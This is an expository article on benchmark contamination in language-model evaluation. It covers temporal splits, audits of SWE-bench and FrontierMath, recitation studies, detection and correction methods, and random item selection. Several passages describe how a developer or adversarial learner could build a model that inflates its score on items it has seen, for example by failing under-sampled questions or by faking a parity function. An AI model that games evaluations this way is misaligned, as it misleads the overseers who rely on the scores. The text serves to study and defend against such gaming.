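### Items dated after training

A temporal split compares a model's scores on items published before and after its training cut-off, the date of the latest text in its training data. Contests and software projects constantly produce new problems, so evaluators don't have to write their own. *Test of Time* lists LiveCodeBench and LiveBench among the benchmarks that researchers have analysed with temporal splits.

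These comparisons often use few items. The two AIME papers from one year contain 30 problems in total. At a pass rate of 50%, a year's score has a standard error of 9 points, so the gap between two years has to exceed 25 points to be statistically significant. Contest setters also don't guarantee equal difficulty from year to year.

An experiment in deliberate contamination shows how comparing years can mislead. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes three fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on 15,000 clean examples, the second on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete test sets, including both years of the AIME, and the third on 1.2 million clean examples.

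| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 29.2% | 21.7% | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples and the test sets | 40.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 62.5% | 60.0% | 61.2% |

An evaluator who treated 2025 as the fresh year would find a gap of 7.5 points for the first version and none for the contaminated one. By the simple formula, the standard error of the first gap is 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The contaminated version has no gap because it trained on both years, and a temporal split detects contamination only if the later items are fresh.

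Some developers publish no training cut-off date, and a date for the main training data may not cover later fine-tuning. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of 159 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of a similar benchmark, assumed a cut-off three months before release when the developer gave no date. Very few of the tasks are fresh by date, because most come from before 2023 and nearly all leading models except GPT-4 have cut-offs in 2024 or later.

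*BenchChecker* also used a statistical test for exposure, which flagged the repositories in both benchmarks for every closed model. This is unsurprising for popular open-source libraries, and a model that has seen a library's code has not necessarily seen the repair that a task asks for. Closed models did significantly worse on the samples that remained after decontamination. The drop is consistent with memorization, but code with fewer signs of exposure may also be less familiar in style and harder to repair.

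A difference in difficulty between seen and fresh items can hide a gap or look like one. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover the findings of scientific papers, and scores them on how many of the known findings they report and how many of their claims are correct. It groups 40 tasks by difficulty and compares those from papers before and after the cut-off. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 ± 8.7 on easy tasks from earlier papers and 42.1 ± 21.4 on easy tasks from later ones. But on hard tasks it scored higher with later papers (20.1) than with earlier ones (12.2). A GPT-5 agent's scores showed no consistent advantage for earlier papers either. If the ± figures are standard errors, even the 22.5-point gap on easy tasks has a standard error of 23 points, so these results can't rule out contamination on the scale that Zhang and colleagues found.

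Developers have started making their own fresh test sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a test built from software vulnerabilities found in the previous three months, because exposure to older ones might have affected benchmark results. Astra outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on it by a wide margin. Astra's lead therefore doesn't depend on old vulnerabilities, but comparing two models doesn't show how much either model's score differs between seen and fresh items.

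### Audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 public code repositories. A model receives a description of a fault and has to repair the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported faulty tests and test items in the training data.

To check whether models had seen the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 could see the official fix, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when the only information about it in the prompt was its ID number.

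OpenAI also had engineers review the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They judged about 82 of these (59.4%) to have serious faults. Some tests required a particular function name, and others checked for features, that the task description didn't mention.

Faulty tests normally lower scores, but they also increase the advantage of having seen the answer. For example, a test may require an arbitrary name that a capable programmer couldn't guess but a model could supply if it had memorized the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included both a parameter that the task description didn't require and the software version that introduced it.

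Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task test, or about 3.5 published standard errors. The 6.2 points are not a measured gap, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the tasks by inference from the surrounding code. OpenAI had no equivalent set of fresh repairs to test the models on.

The leading score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no model could legitimately pass the 82 tasks the audit found faulty, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, only 1.5 standard errors above the leading score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

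OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there, and no complete official repairs. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the leading score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review that combined automated checks with a researcher's judgement found that 200 of the tasks (27.4%) were broken. Human engineers who reviewed the same candidate tasks judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

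The published standard error at 80.3% would be 1.5 points. The two reviews differ on 6.7% of the benchmark, more than four times that standard error.

The first review classed 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks as broken because their tests were too lenient. The other broken tasks, about 23% of the benchmark, have tests or instructions that should make them hard to pass honestly. Yet the leading model failed only 19.7% of all tasks, so it must have passed at least a few of these. It could have guessed the missing requirement, worked it out from nearby code or remembered it. The audit assessed the quality of the tasks and didn't measure how much exposure contributed.

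SWE-Bench Pro draws on both public and private repositories, so an evaluator could compare scores on the two. With 250 private tasks and a pass rate near 80%, a gap would have to exceed 5.7 points to be statistically significant. Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret, because companies' private code may be harder to change than open-source code.

### FrontierMath's held-out problems

The best-documented case of unequal access is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of which OpenAI paid for. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned for the main set and has the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it was to receive only the statements. In a reply on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online discussion from January 2025, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement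 that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material.

Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 50 still harder problems. After setting aside a few public examples, it tests models on 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in 2026, OpenAI had all 290 statements in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, and neither for the other 20. The 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 can therefore reveal training on the solutions to the other 237, but OpenAI could still have used the statements of those 53 to prepare a model.

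The table compares OpenAI's models on the two parts. The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count problems solved in either of two runs. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points | 11 |
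| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | 10 points | 8 |

On Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction that contamination would produce. It is more than three times the standard error of the overall score (2.9 points for 290 problems), but only 1.3 times its own standard error. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 25 points. Epoch correctly says the difference isn't significant, but the result is also compatible with an inflation of 10 points.

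On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch says the gap for GPT-5.4 Pro isn't significant. It is 2.2 standard errors by the simple formula, which would normally count as significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives a p-value of 0.07. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the same test gives 0.03. Contamination can't explain a gap in this direction. The 20 held-out problems may be easier for these models, but the three results aren't independent evidence of that, because they involve the same 48 problems and related models.

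If the held-out problems are easier, the comparison could miss a real advantage on the others. Epoch could check by comparing another developer's scores on the two sets. If a Google model also did 30 points better on the held-out problems, OpenAI's models would have gained nothing detectable from the access. If it did 50 points better, the 20-point difference would need explaining.

Faulty problems add more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 12 more. All the results in the table predate the revision. If the errors were more common in one part than in the other, they would have created a gap even without contamination. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, an earlier correction of two problems changed the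 scores of several models. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both, which raised its score on the 48 problems by about 4 percentage points.

A hidden problem can also have a public route to its answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that shortened the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. The benchmark allows web searches, so this was within the rules.

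In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a score of 98% on Tier 4. If that covers the 41 private problems left after the revision, Astra failed only one. At least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems must remain, so even if the failure was among them, Astra solved at least 92% of them (12 of 13). Privileged access could therefore explain very little of the score, unless OpenAI had gained access to more problems in the meantime.

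An earlier disagreement over FrontierMath shows that a significance test can't identify what caused a gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that OpenAI claimed over 25% for its o3 model in December 2024, while Epoch measured about 10% the following April. OpenAI's figure may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch's came from 290, which would make the standard error of the difference 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that, too large to attribute to chance. But the model and the problem set both differed, and Epoch said OpenAI might also have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power.

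### Whether rankings survive

Recht and colleagues found that models scored much lower on fresh items, but their ranking was almost unchanged. On GSM1k, the gaps differed between model families, so old scores were less reliable for judging which of two models was better. The largest such differences so far appear in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined four base models on 20 benchmarks.

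The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the official answer all matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, recited 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% and 0.8%.

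*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then marks every recited item wrong, which changes the ranking.

| Base model | Original average | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2% | 68.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 76.5% |

ERNIE falls from first to last when recited items are marked wrong, while Hy3 and DeepSeek barely change. This treatment is harsh, because a model might have solved many recited items without having seen them. ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems, so the simple formula gives a standard error of zero. It had recited all but six of them, so marking the recited ones wrong reduces its score to 3.7%, even though it solved every problem it hadn't recited.

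On GSM8K, the same arithmetic gives ERNIE about 92% on recited problems and 86% on the rest, a gap of 6 points with a standard error of 2.3. That is much smaller than the 74 points ERNIE loses when all the recited problems count as wrong. The 6-point gap may understate the difference between seen and fresh items, since a model that can recite four-fifths of a test has probably trained on the rest. Likewise, Hy3 and DeepSeek may have trained on items that they can't reproduce word for word.

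The study also tested two newer models on 89 coding tasks, first with the original requirements and then with altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi stayed ahead, and the similar drops could mean that both models had overfitted to the familiar tasks or that the altered tasks were harder. No one has tested all four base models on problems written after they were trained, so their order on fresh items is unknown, and ERNIE could rank anywhere from first to last.

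## What can be learned from items already seen

Writing fresh items takes time and money, so evaluators often have only a model's answers to items that its developer may have used. Those answers can still support a conclusion if the evaluator has other information. It may help to know that a few questions make up most of the target population, or which items the developer put into the training data and how often.

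### A sample shared with the developer

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, drops the independence condition and describes evaluation as a game between a learner and an evaluator. Both receive the same $n$ questions and answers, drawn at random from the target population. The learner builds a model $f$ using this sample and anything else she knows. The evaluator also sees the model's outputs on the sample and has to estimate the model's pass rate $\mu(f)$ over the whole population.

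Let $\hat\mu$ be the evaluator's estimate. In terms of pass rates, Talwar's definition requires an error limit $e(n)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\sup_f\,(\hat\mu-\mu(f))\Big]\le e(n) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\inf_f\,(\hat\mu-\mu(f))\Big]\ge -e(n)$$

where $S$ is the sample. The pass rate is evaluable if $e(n)$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows, for every population and answer key that the evaluator considers possible. The ordinary standard error fixes the model first and then averages over samples. Here the worst model comes after the sample, so the limit has to hold even for a learner who builds the model to mislead the evaluator about that particular sample.

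The definition also covers other averages of per-item scores between 0 and 1, such as the rate at which a model invents web addresses.

### Why the questions have to repeat

Talwar proves that the evaluator can succeed only if a small number of questions make up nearly all of the population. Suppose the learner builds one of two models. Both answer every question in the sample correctly, but on all other questions one is always right and the other is always wrong. The evaluator sees the same outputs from either model, so the estimate must be the same for both. Their true pass rates differ by the share of the population outside the sample, so the estimate is wrong by at least half that share for at least one of them.

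For a mathematics test whose questions almost never recur, close to 100% of the possible questions are unseen. The evaluator can do no better than guess a score of 50%, which could be wrong by up to 50 points. Adding items helps only if they cover a noticeable part of the population of possible questions.

When questions do repeat, the evaluator can use a simple algorithm:

1. Split the shared sample into two parts.
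2. List the questions in the first part, with the model's output on each.
3. Go through the second part. If a question is on the list, mark the model's output against the answer key. If it isn't, count it as wrong.
4. Report the share marked right.

Talwar's example is a chatbot for a transit agency. Many users will ask "How much is a monthly pass?", and the chatbot needs to answer correctly even if that question appears all over the internet and in its training data. Removing it from the test because of contamination would make the test less representative of the chatbot's work. Suppose listed questions make up 92% of queries, and the chatbot correctly answers listed questions that make up 85% of all queries. The algorithm returns about 85%, and the true pass rate is between 85% and 93%, apart from sampling error.

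This resembles the earlier case of customers who ask only a fixed list of 400 questions, but here the evaluator doesn't need to know the list or how common each question is. Talwar also gives a version that estimates from the sample how concentrated the questions are. Its limits on the pass rate hold with high probability for any population, but they are narrow only if a few questions dominate.

Some real populations are concentrated in a small number of common items. Talwar cites a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit in which 1,000 of the 3.46 million distinct words account for nearly three-quarters of the text, and 10,000 account for nearly 93%. That could help someone testing a program that reads English aloud. Talwar also cites a finding that over 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks. This is weaker support because two prompts can belong to the same task and have different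 answers, so a model that can summarize one document may fail on another.

### The price of exposure

Talwar's Theorem 4 gives a number of items that is always enough when each question has one correct answer. Let $k$ be the number of common questions and $\gamma$ the share of the population outside them. With

$$n = \frac{k\ln(k/\delta)}{\alpha} + \frac{2\left(k\ln(1+1/\alpha)+\ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\alpha^2}$$

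seen items, the estimate is within $3\alpha+\gamma$ of the true pass rate, except with probability at most $2\delta$. For $k=100$ and $\alpha=\delta=0.05$, the first term is 15,202 and the second is 246,513. The evaluator therefore needs about 262,000 seen items to get within 15 points plus the leftover share, with 90% confidence.

Far fewer items would be needed if they were fresh. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages, 67 independent fresh items are enough to keep the error within 15 points with 90% confidence, and 82 are enough with 95% confidence. There is no leftover share to add, and the number needed doesn't depend on how many different questions exist.

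The 262,000 is a worst-case bound, and much of it comes from the generality of the proof. Suppose the 100 questions cover the whole population, so $\gamma=0$, and the evaluator simply reports the pass rate on the shared sample. If question $x$ has share $p_x$ in the population and $\hat p_x$ in the sample, no model can make that estimate wrong by more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x|\hat p_x-p_x|$$

On average, this is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{k/n}$. About 1,640 items are enough to keep the error within 15 points with 90% confidence. In this case, seen items are still less informative than fresh ones, but by a factor of about 25 instead of 4,000.

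A learner could cause an error of this kind by exploiting chance variation in the sample. Suppose the 100 questions are equally common and the sample has 500 items, so each question appears five times on average. The learner, who knows the true frequencies, builds a model that fails every question appearing fewer than five times. These questions, about 44 in all, make up 44% of the population but only 26.5% of the sample, so the model scores 73.5% while its true pass rate is 56%. No ordinary developer would do this. Talwar acknowledges that the negative result relies on "a very adversarial learner", and leaves open which restrictions on the learner an evaluator could verify.

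### Asking the model more questions

An evaluator who can query the model may be able to use new questions without knowing their answers. These unlabelled questions are often easy to get. For example, a transit agency receives plenty of new queries from its users, but someone has to write the correct replies.

Unlabelled questions can't fully replace labelled ones. If two rules agree on every labelled question but differ elsewhere, the model may follow one while the correct answers follow the other. Querying the model on unlabelled questions shows which rule it follows, but not which rule is correct. Talwar therefore assumes that the labelled sample is large enough to distinguish the rules under consideration.

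Even then, checking the labelled answers isn't enough. Suppose the task is to compute a parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s contain a 1. A dishonest learner can build a model that gives the correct answers on the labelled strings but computes a different parity function everywhere else. The model almost exactly matches a function of the right type, but it is wrong on about half of all random strings.

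The evaluator can expose the dishonest model with a self-corrector, a procedure that works out what the model's answer to one question should be from its answers to others. To check a string $x$, the evaluator picks a random string $r$ and flips the bits of $x$ wherever $r$ has a 1. For any parity function, the values at the resulting string and at $r$ determine the value at $x$. If the model disagrees with some parity function on 10% of strings, each check recovers that function's value at $x$ at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over many checks is almost always right. For the dishonest model, the votes recover the wrong parity function, which disagrees with about half of the labelled answers.

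Talwar proves that this works for parity functions and some other simple classes, with an error that depends on how closely the model follows a function in the class. Nobody has a comparable class for the correct answers to general mathematics or programming questions. The most similar practical method Talwar mentions is reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, which can reveal that a model has memorized the letter of the answer.

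### A test based on the order of items

If the evaluator can't check the answers in this way, knowing whether the model saw the benchmark can still help. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Its null hypothesis, that the model is independent of the test set, is close to the independence condition.

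The method uses the order of the items in the published file. If the items are exchangeable, every order is equally likely to have become the published one, and a model that never saw the file has no reason to favour it. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. The evaluator calculates the probability that the model gives to the file in its published order, then does the same for many random shuffles. With $m$ shuffles, the p-value is

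$$\hat p = \frac{1+\text{number of shuffles more probable than the published order}}{m+1}$$

With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't go below about 0.01. A faster version of the test splits the file into sections, compares the published order with the average shuffle in each section, and combines the differences in a t-test.

To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The faster version of the method did not detect the three test sets included once (p-values between 0.16 and 0.48), but it gave p-values of $2\times10^{-11}$ or smaller for those included ten times or more. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

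The guarantee depends on the items being published in random order. When Oren and colleagues ran the test on MMLU's separate subject files, it flagged 14 files for models that couldn't have trained on them, probably because the items in those files aren't in random order. They recommend that benchmark makers shuffle the items before publication and say publicly that they did. The test also misses paraphrases, and a developer who shuffled the items before training would probably escape detection.

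A small p-value is evidence that the independence condition failed, but it doesn't measure the resulting bias, because the model may have learned the order of items it could already solve. A large p-value doesn't rule out a few copies of the test in the training data, or any number of paraphrases.

### How much bias a detector can miss

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how large the exposed share of a benchmark has to be before a detector is likely to find it. Their detectors give each item a score, such as the average probability of its words according to the model. Let $e$ be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. With $m$ items and a 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest exposed share that the detector has an 80% chance of finding is about

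$$\frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Multiplying this share by the average gain per exposed item, $g$, gives the bias in the score. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, so the smallest bias the detector is likely to find is about $5g/e$ standard errors. The number of items cancels out because lengthening the test and checking every item makes the detector more sensitive but shrinks the standard error just as fast.

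Shihab and colleagues measured the separation for one small model (160 million parameters). They trained it on four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension items, compared these with 200 held-out items, and subtracted the difference that appeared without contamination. The table applies their results to a 500-item test, using the assumption from earlier examples that exposure raises an item's expected score by 45 points.

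| What the model trained on | Separation, $e$ | Smallest share likely to be found | Bias at that share | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 11% | 5.0 points | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 16% | 7.1 points | 3.2 |
| Words in shuffled order | 0.44 | 25% | 11.4 points | 5.1 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | None | n/a | n/a |

Even for exact copies, a detector can have a one-in-five chance of missing a bias of 2.2 standard errors. With that much bias, a nominal 95% interval contains the true pass rate only about 40% of the time. Larger models may memorize more and be easier to check. Paraphrases may raise scores by less than 45 points, which would reduce the bias in the second row.

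The formula can underestimate how many items are needed. In all nine settings that passed the study's validity checks, the number of items it gave produced detection rates between 1% and 74%, instead of the intended 80%. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the normal approximation fails at such small sample sizes, so the approximation may work better at 500 items. Simulating the actual test was a more reliable way to choose the number of items.

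They also derived a lower limit on the exposed share without assuming a particular distribution of detector scores. At 512 items this limit was always zero. That is not evidence that the items were unexposed, because certifying that even 10% to 20% of a benchmark was exposed would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each comparison group.

Contamination detectors also raise false alarms. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. Some detectors give a model the beginning of an item and check whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that when the model sees the first 80% of a mathematics problem, this method flags 8.6% of the problems it should clear, even when it requires an exact match. The last few words of a problem are often easy to guess. The 8.6% estimate comes from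 only 60 problems across several models. Conversely, models fine-tuned from heavily flagged base models could recall almost nothing, although the base models' exposure may still have affected the fine-tuned models' scores.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines detectors that look for traces of memorization in a model's internal activations. In simulations without contamination, a simple version raised false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the analyst's control set. A detector's false-alarm rate on one set of controls may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on another.

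### Spiking the training data

A cooperating developer can provide much better information. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers insert some test items into the training data at known rates and keep others out. Because the inserted items are chosen at random, any systematic difference between them and the held-out items comes from training on them. The developer can use this difference to estimate the probability that the model has memorized any other item.

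The method uses two estimates for each item. The first, $\hat m_i$, is the probability that item $i$ was in the training data. It comes from a detector score $z_i$, which the developer converts to a probability by fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the inserted and held-out items:

$$\hat m_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bz_i)}}$$

The second, $\hat c_i$, is the probability that the model would have got the item right without contamination. One way to estimate it is to measure another language model's confidence in the correct answer and calibrate that confidence on held-out items.

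Wei and colleagues compare four estimators of the clean pass rate. With $s_i$ for the model's score on item $i$, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{naive:}\quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\\
\text{weighting:}\quad & \frac{\sum_i(1-\hat m_i)\,s_i}{\sum_i(1-\hat m_i)}\\
\text{imputation:}\quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\hat c_i\\
\text{combined:}\quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\hat m_i\hat c_i+(1-\hat m_i)\,s_i\right]
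\end{aligned}$$

The naive estimator is the ordinary pass rate. Weighting gives less influence to items that the model has probably seen, and drops an item completely when $\hat m_i=1$. Imputation replaces the model's score on every item with the prediction for that item. The combined estimator keeps the observed score for items that are probably clean and uses the prediction for those probably contaminated.

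Weighting works if the leaked items are like the others. Suppose 150 of 500 items leaked at random, and the model would get 50% of any group of items right without contamination. It gets 95% of the leaked items right, so its score on all 500 is 63.5%. Dropping the leaked items, which gives them zero weight, leaves 350 items and the correct score of 50%.

Now suppose the 150 leaked items were the hard ones, and the model would have got only 20% of them right without the leak. If its clean pass rate on the whole test is still 50%, it must get about 63% of the other 350 right. Even though the evaluator identified every leak, dropping the leaked items gives a score 13 points too high, because the remaining items are easier than the full test. Hard items might well leak more often, for example because people discuss them more online. Correcting the score then requires an estimate of how the model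 would have done on the missing hard items.

### The Hubble simulation

Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on a pair of Hubble models. Both models have 8 billion parameters and the same ordinary training data, but one was also trained on test items from five benchmarks, with each item randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The other model provides the clean pass rate that the estimators try to recover.

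The researchers set aside about half of the items to calibrate the predictions. They repeatedly drew 500-item tests from the rest, with 30% of the items in each test contaminated. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on MMLU, in percentage points. The last three rows use heavily repeated items that were easy, medium or hard for the clean model.

| Leaked items | Naive | Weighting | Imputation | Combined |
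|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy items | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium items | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard items | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

The combined estimator reduced the typical error from 13.1 points to 1.8 when heavily repeated items leaked at random. Correction is less useful for items that appeared once. The detector could barely distinguish them from clean items, but they also inflated the score very little.

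When hard items leaked, the naive error was 29.2 points, close to the 30-point maximum possible with 30% of the test contaminated. The model must therefore have gone from failing nearly all of the leaked items to solving nearly all of them. Weighting removed only about a quarter of the error. Imputation had the smallest error, but it was still 10.5 points, more than four ordinary standard errors for a 500-item test.

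Correction can also make an accurate score less accurate. Leaking the easy items hardly changed the model's score, because it would have solved them anyway, but the combined estimator introduced an error of 11.2 points. A developer who doesn't know whether easy or hard items leaked can't tell from the score which row of the table applies. Trying all four estimators and publishing the highest result would add the kind of selection bias described earlier.

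Results also differed between benchmarks. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the naive estimate had an error of 24.0 points when heavily repeated items were leaked at random. Weighting reduced the error to 18.2 points, the combined estimator to 9.1, and imputation to 1.4. The combined estimator still uses part of an inflated score whenever $\hat m_i$ is below 1, which may explain why it did worse than imputation.

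### What spiking requires

Wei and colleagues found that about ten items were enough to calibrate $\hat m_i$, because the conversion has only two numbers to fit. Ten fresh items would be nearly useless as a test, with a standard error of about 16 points. The predictions of correct answers needed several hundred items before imputation matched weighting. With that many clean items, the developer might do better to use them as a new test, since 400 would give a standard error of 2.5 points without any correction.

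Spiking may therefore be most useful for benchmarks with few clean items left. A developer can't insert items from a benchmark that appears after training, but a detector's calibration can carry over from other inserted text. Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages and used them to correct MMLU scores by weighting. For heavily repeated items, the typical error fell from 13.1 points to 5.5, close to the 4.7 from calibrating the same detector on MMLU itself. For items repeated 16 times, the Wikipedia calibration gave an error of 6.9 points, slightly worse than the 6.4 without correction.

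The simulation covers only exact copies, so a calibration based on it could underestimate exposure to paraphrases, which are harder to detect. Wei and colleagues also treat any improvement on items that weren't in the training data as real learning, so their correction does not remove the benefit of training on similar items. The method also depends on the developer keeping an honest record of what it inserted and sharing it with anyone who needs to check the correction.

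### The error of a corrected score

A corrected score needs a larger standard error than an ordinary one, because the correction is itself an estimate. Rearranging the combined estimator makes this clearer:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{comb}} = \bar s-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\hat m_i\,(s_i-\hat c_i)$$

The second term is the correction. It is roughly the exposed share $h$ multiplied by the average gain $g$ on exposed items. If the errors in the score, the share and the gain are independent, the variance of the corrected score is about

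$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar s)^2+g^2\,\mathrm{SE}(h)^2+h^2\,\mathrm{SE}(g)^2$$

Suppose a model scores 63.5% on 500 items. The developer estimates that 30% of the items leaked, with a standard error of 5 points, and that leaking raised the expected score on each of those items by 45 points, with a standard error of 8. The correction is 13.5 points, so the corrected score is 50%. The ordinary standard error is 2.2 points and the correction's is 3.3, which combine to 3.9. The 95% interval therefore extends 7.7 points to either side instead of 4.2.

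Braun's work on detectors shows that ignoring the uncertainty in an estimated baseline can make a result look more significant than it is. The detector subtracts this baseline to remove differences between the two sets of items that are unrelated to memorization. On four audits of deliberately contaminated models, the variation in the estimated baseline was 1.30 to 1.56 times the chance variation that the significance test allowed for. The strongest result had a p-value of 0.0075 when the test treated the baseline as exact, and 0.0745 when it included the baseline's uncertainty.

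One way to include this uncertainty is to redraw both the test items and the calibration items many times, refit the predictions each time, and measure how much the corrected score varies. Refitting matters because keeping the fitted detector fixed can produce more false alarms, at a rate of up to 9% in Braun's simulations, compared with 2% for a method that refitted it.

Which errors to include also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. Wei and colleagues measured errors against the clean pass rate on the same 500 items, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the ordinary sampling error must be added, which raises the combined estimator's typical error from 1.8 points to about 2.9 and weighting's from 6.4 to about 6.8.

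Redrawing items can't reveal an error that affects every redraw, such as a wrong assumption about which items leaked. The evaluator can instead report how far the score would move under different assumptions. In the example with 150 leaked items, suppose the model gets 50% of the 350 clean items right, and nothing is known about how it would have done on the leaked items if they hadn't leaked. Its clean pass rate on the whole test could be anywhere from 35%, if it would have failed every leaked item, to 63.5%, if contamination made no difference. More calibration data of the same kind would reduce the standard error but wouldn't narrow this range.

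A score on fresh items doesn't depend on these assumptions. Even if they all hold, the corrected score, with its standard error of 3.9 points, is about as precise as a score on 160 fresh items.

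## Drawing items the developer cannot predict

An evaluator doesn't need to correct for leaked items if nobody could have known which items the test would contain until the model was finished. The independence condition then becomes a procedure with four steps:

1. Fix the model and everything else that could affect its score, including the prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and marking rules.
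2. Draw the items at random.
3. Run the test, leaving the model no other way to get the answers.
4. Retire the items, or limit what their scores reveal to developers.

The developer has to finish the model before the test items are drawn, so that the model can't depend on which items are chosen. If the items are drawn first, random selection doesn't protect against a developer who learns which ones were chosen, as when 120 leaked items raised a score by 13 points. Retiring the items after the test protects later tests, because developers build their next models after the draw and may have learned something about the items.

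### Election audits

Election officials face a similar problem when they check machine counts against paper ballots. Recounting everything by hand is slow, so they recount a random sample. Suppose they recount 60 of 1,000 precincts, and someone has altered the totals in 50. If the cheat had to choose those 50 before the draw, the sample has about a 4% chance of missing all of them, but a cheat who can wait until after the draw will avoid the 60 sampled precincts, and the audit will find nothing.

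*In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, therefore advises officials to generate the random numbers only once all results are "irrevocably committed". The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets a deadline for this commitment. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after an election, most counties must upload one file listing where every ballot is stored, another containing the machine's reading of each ballot, and a hash of each file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can change the file without changing the hash.

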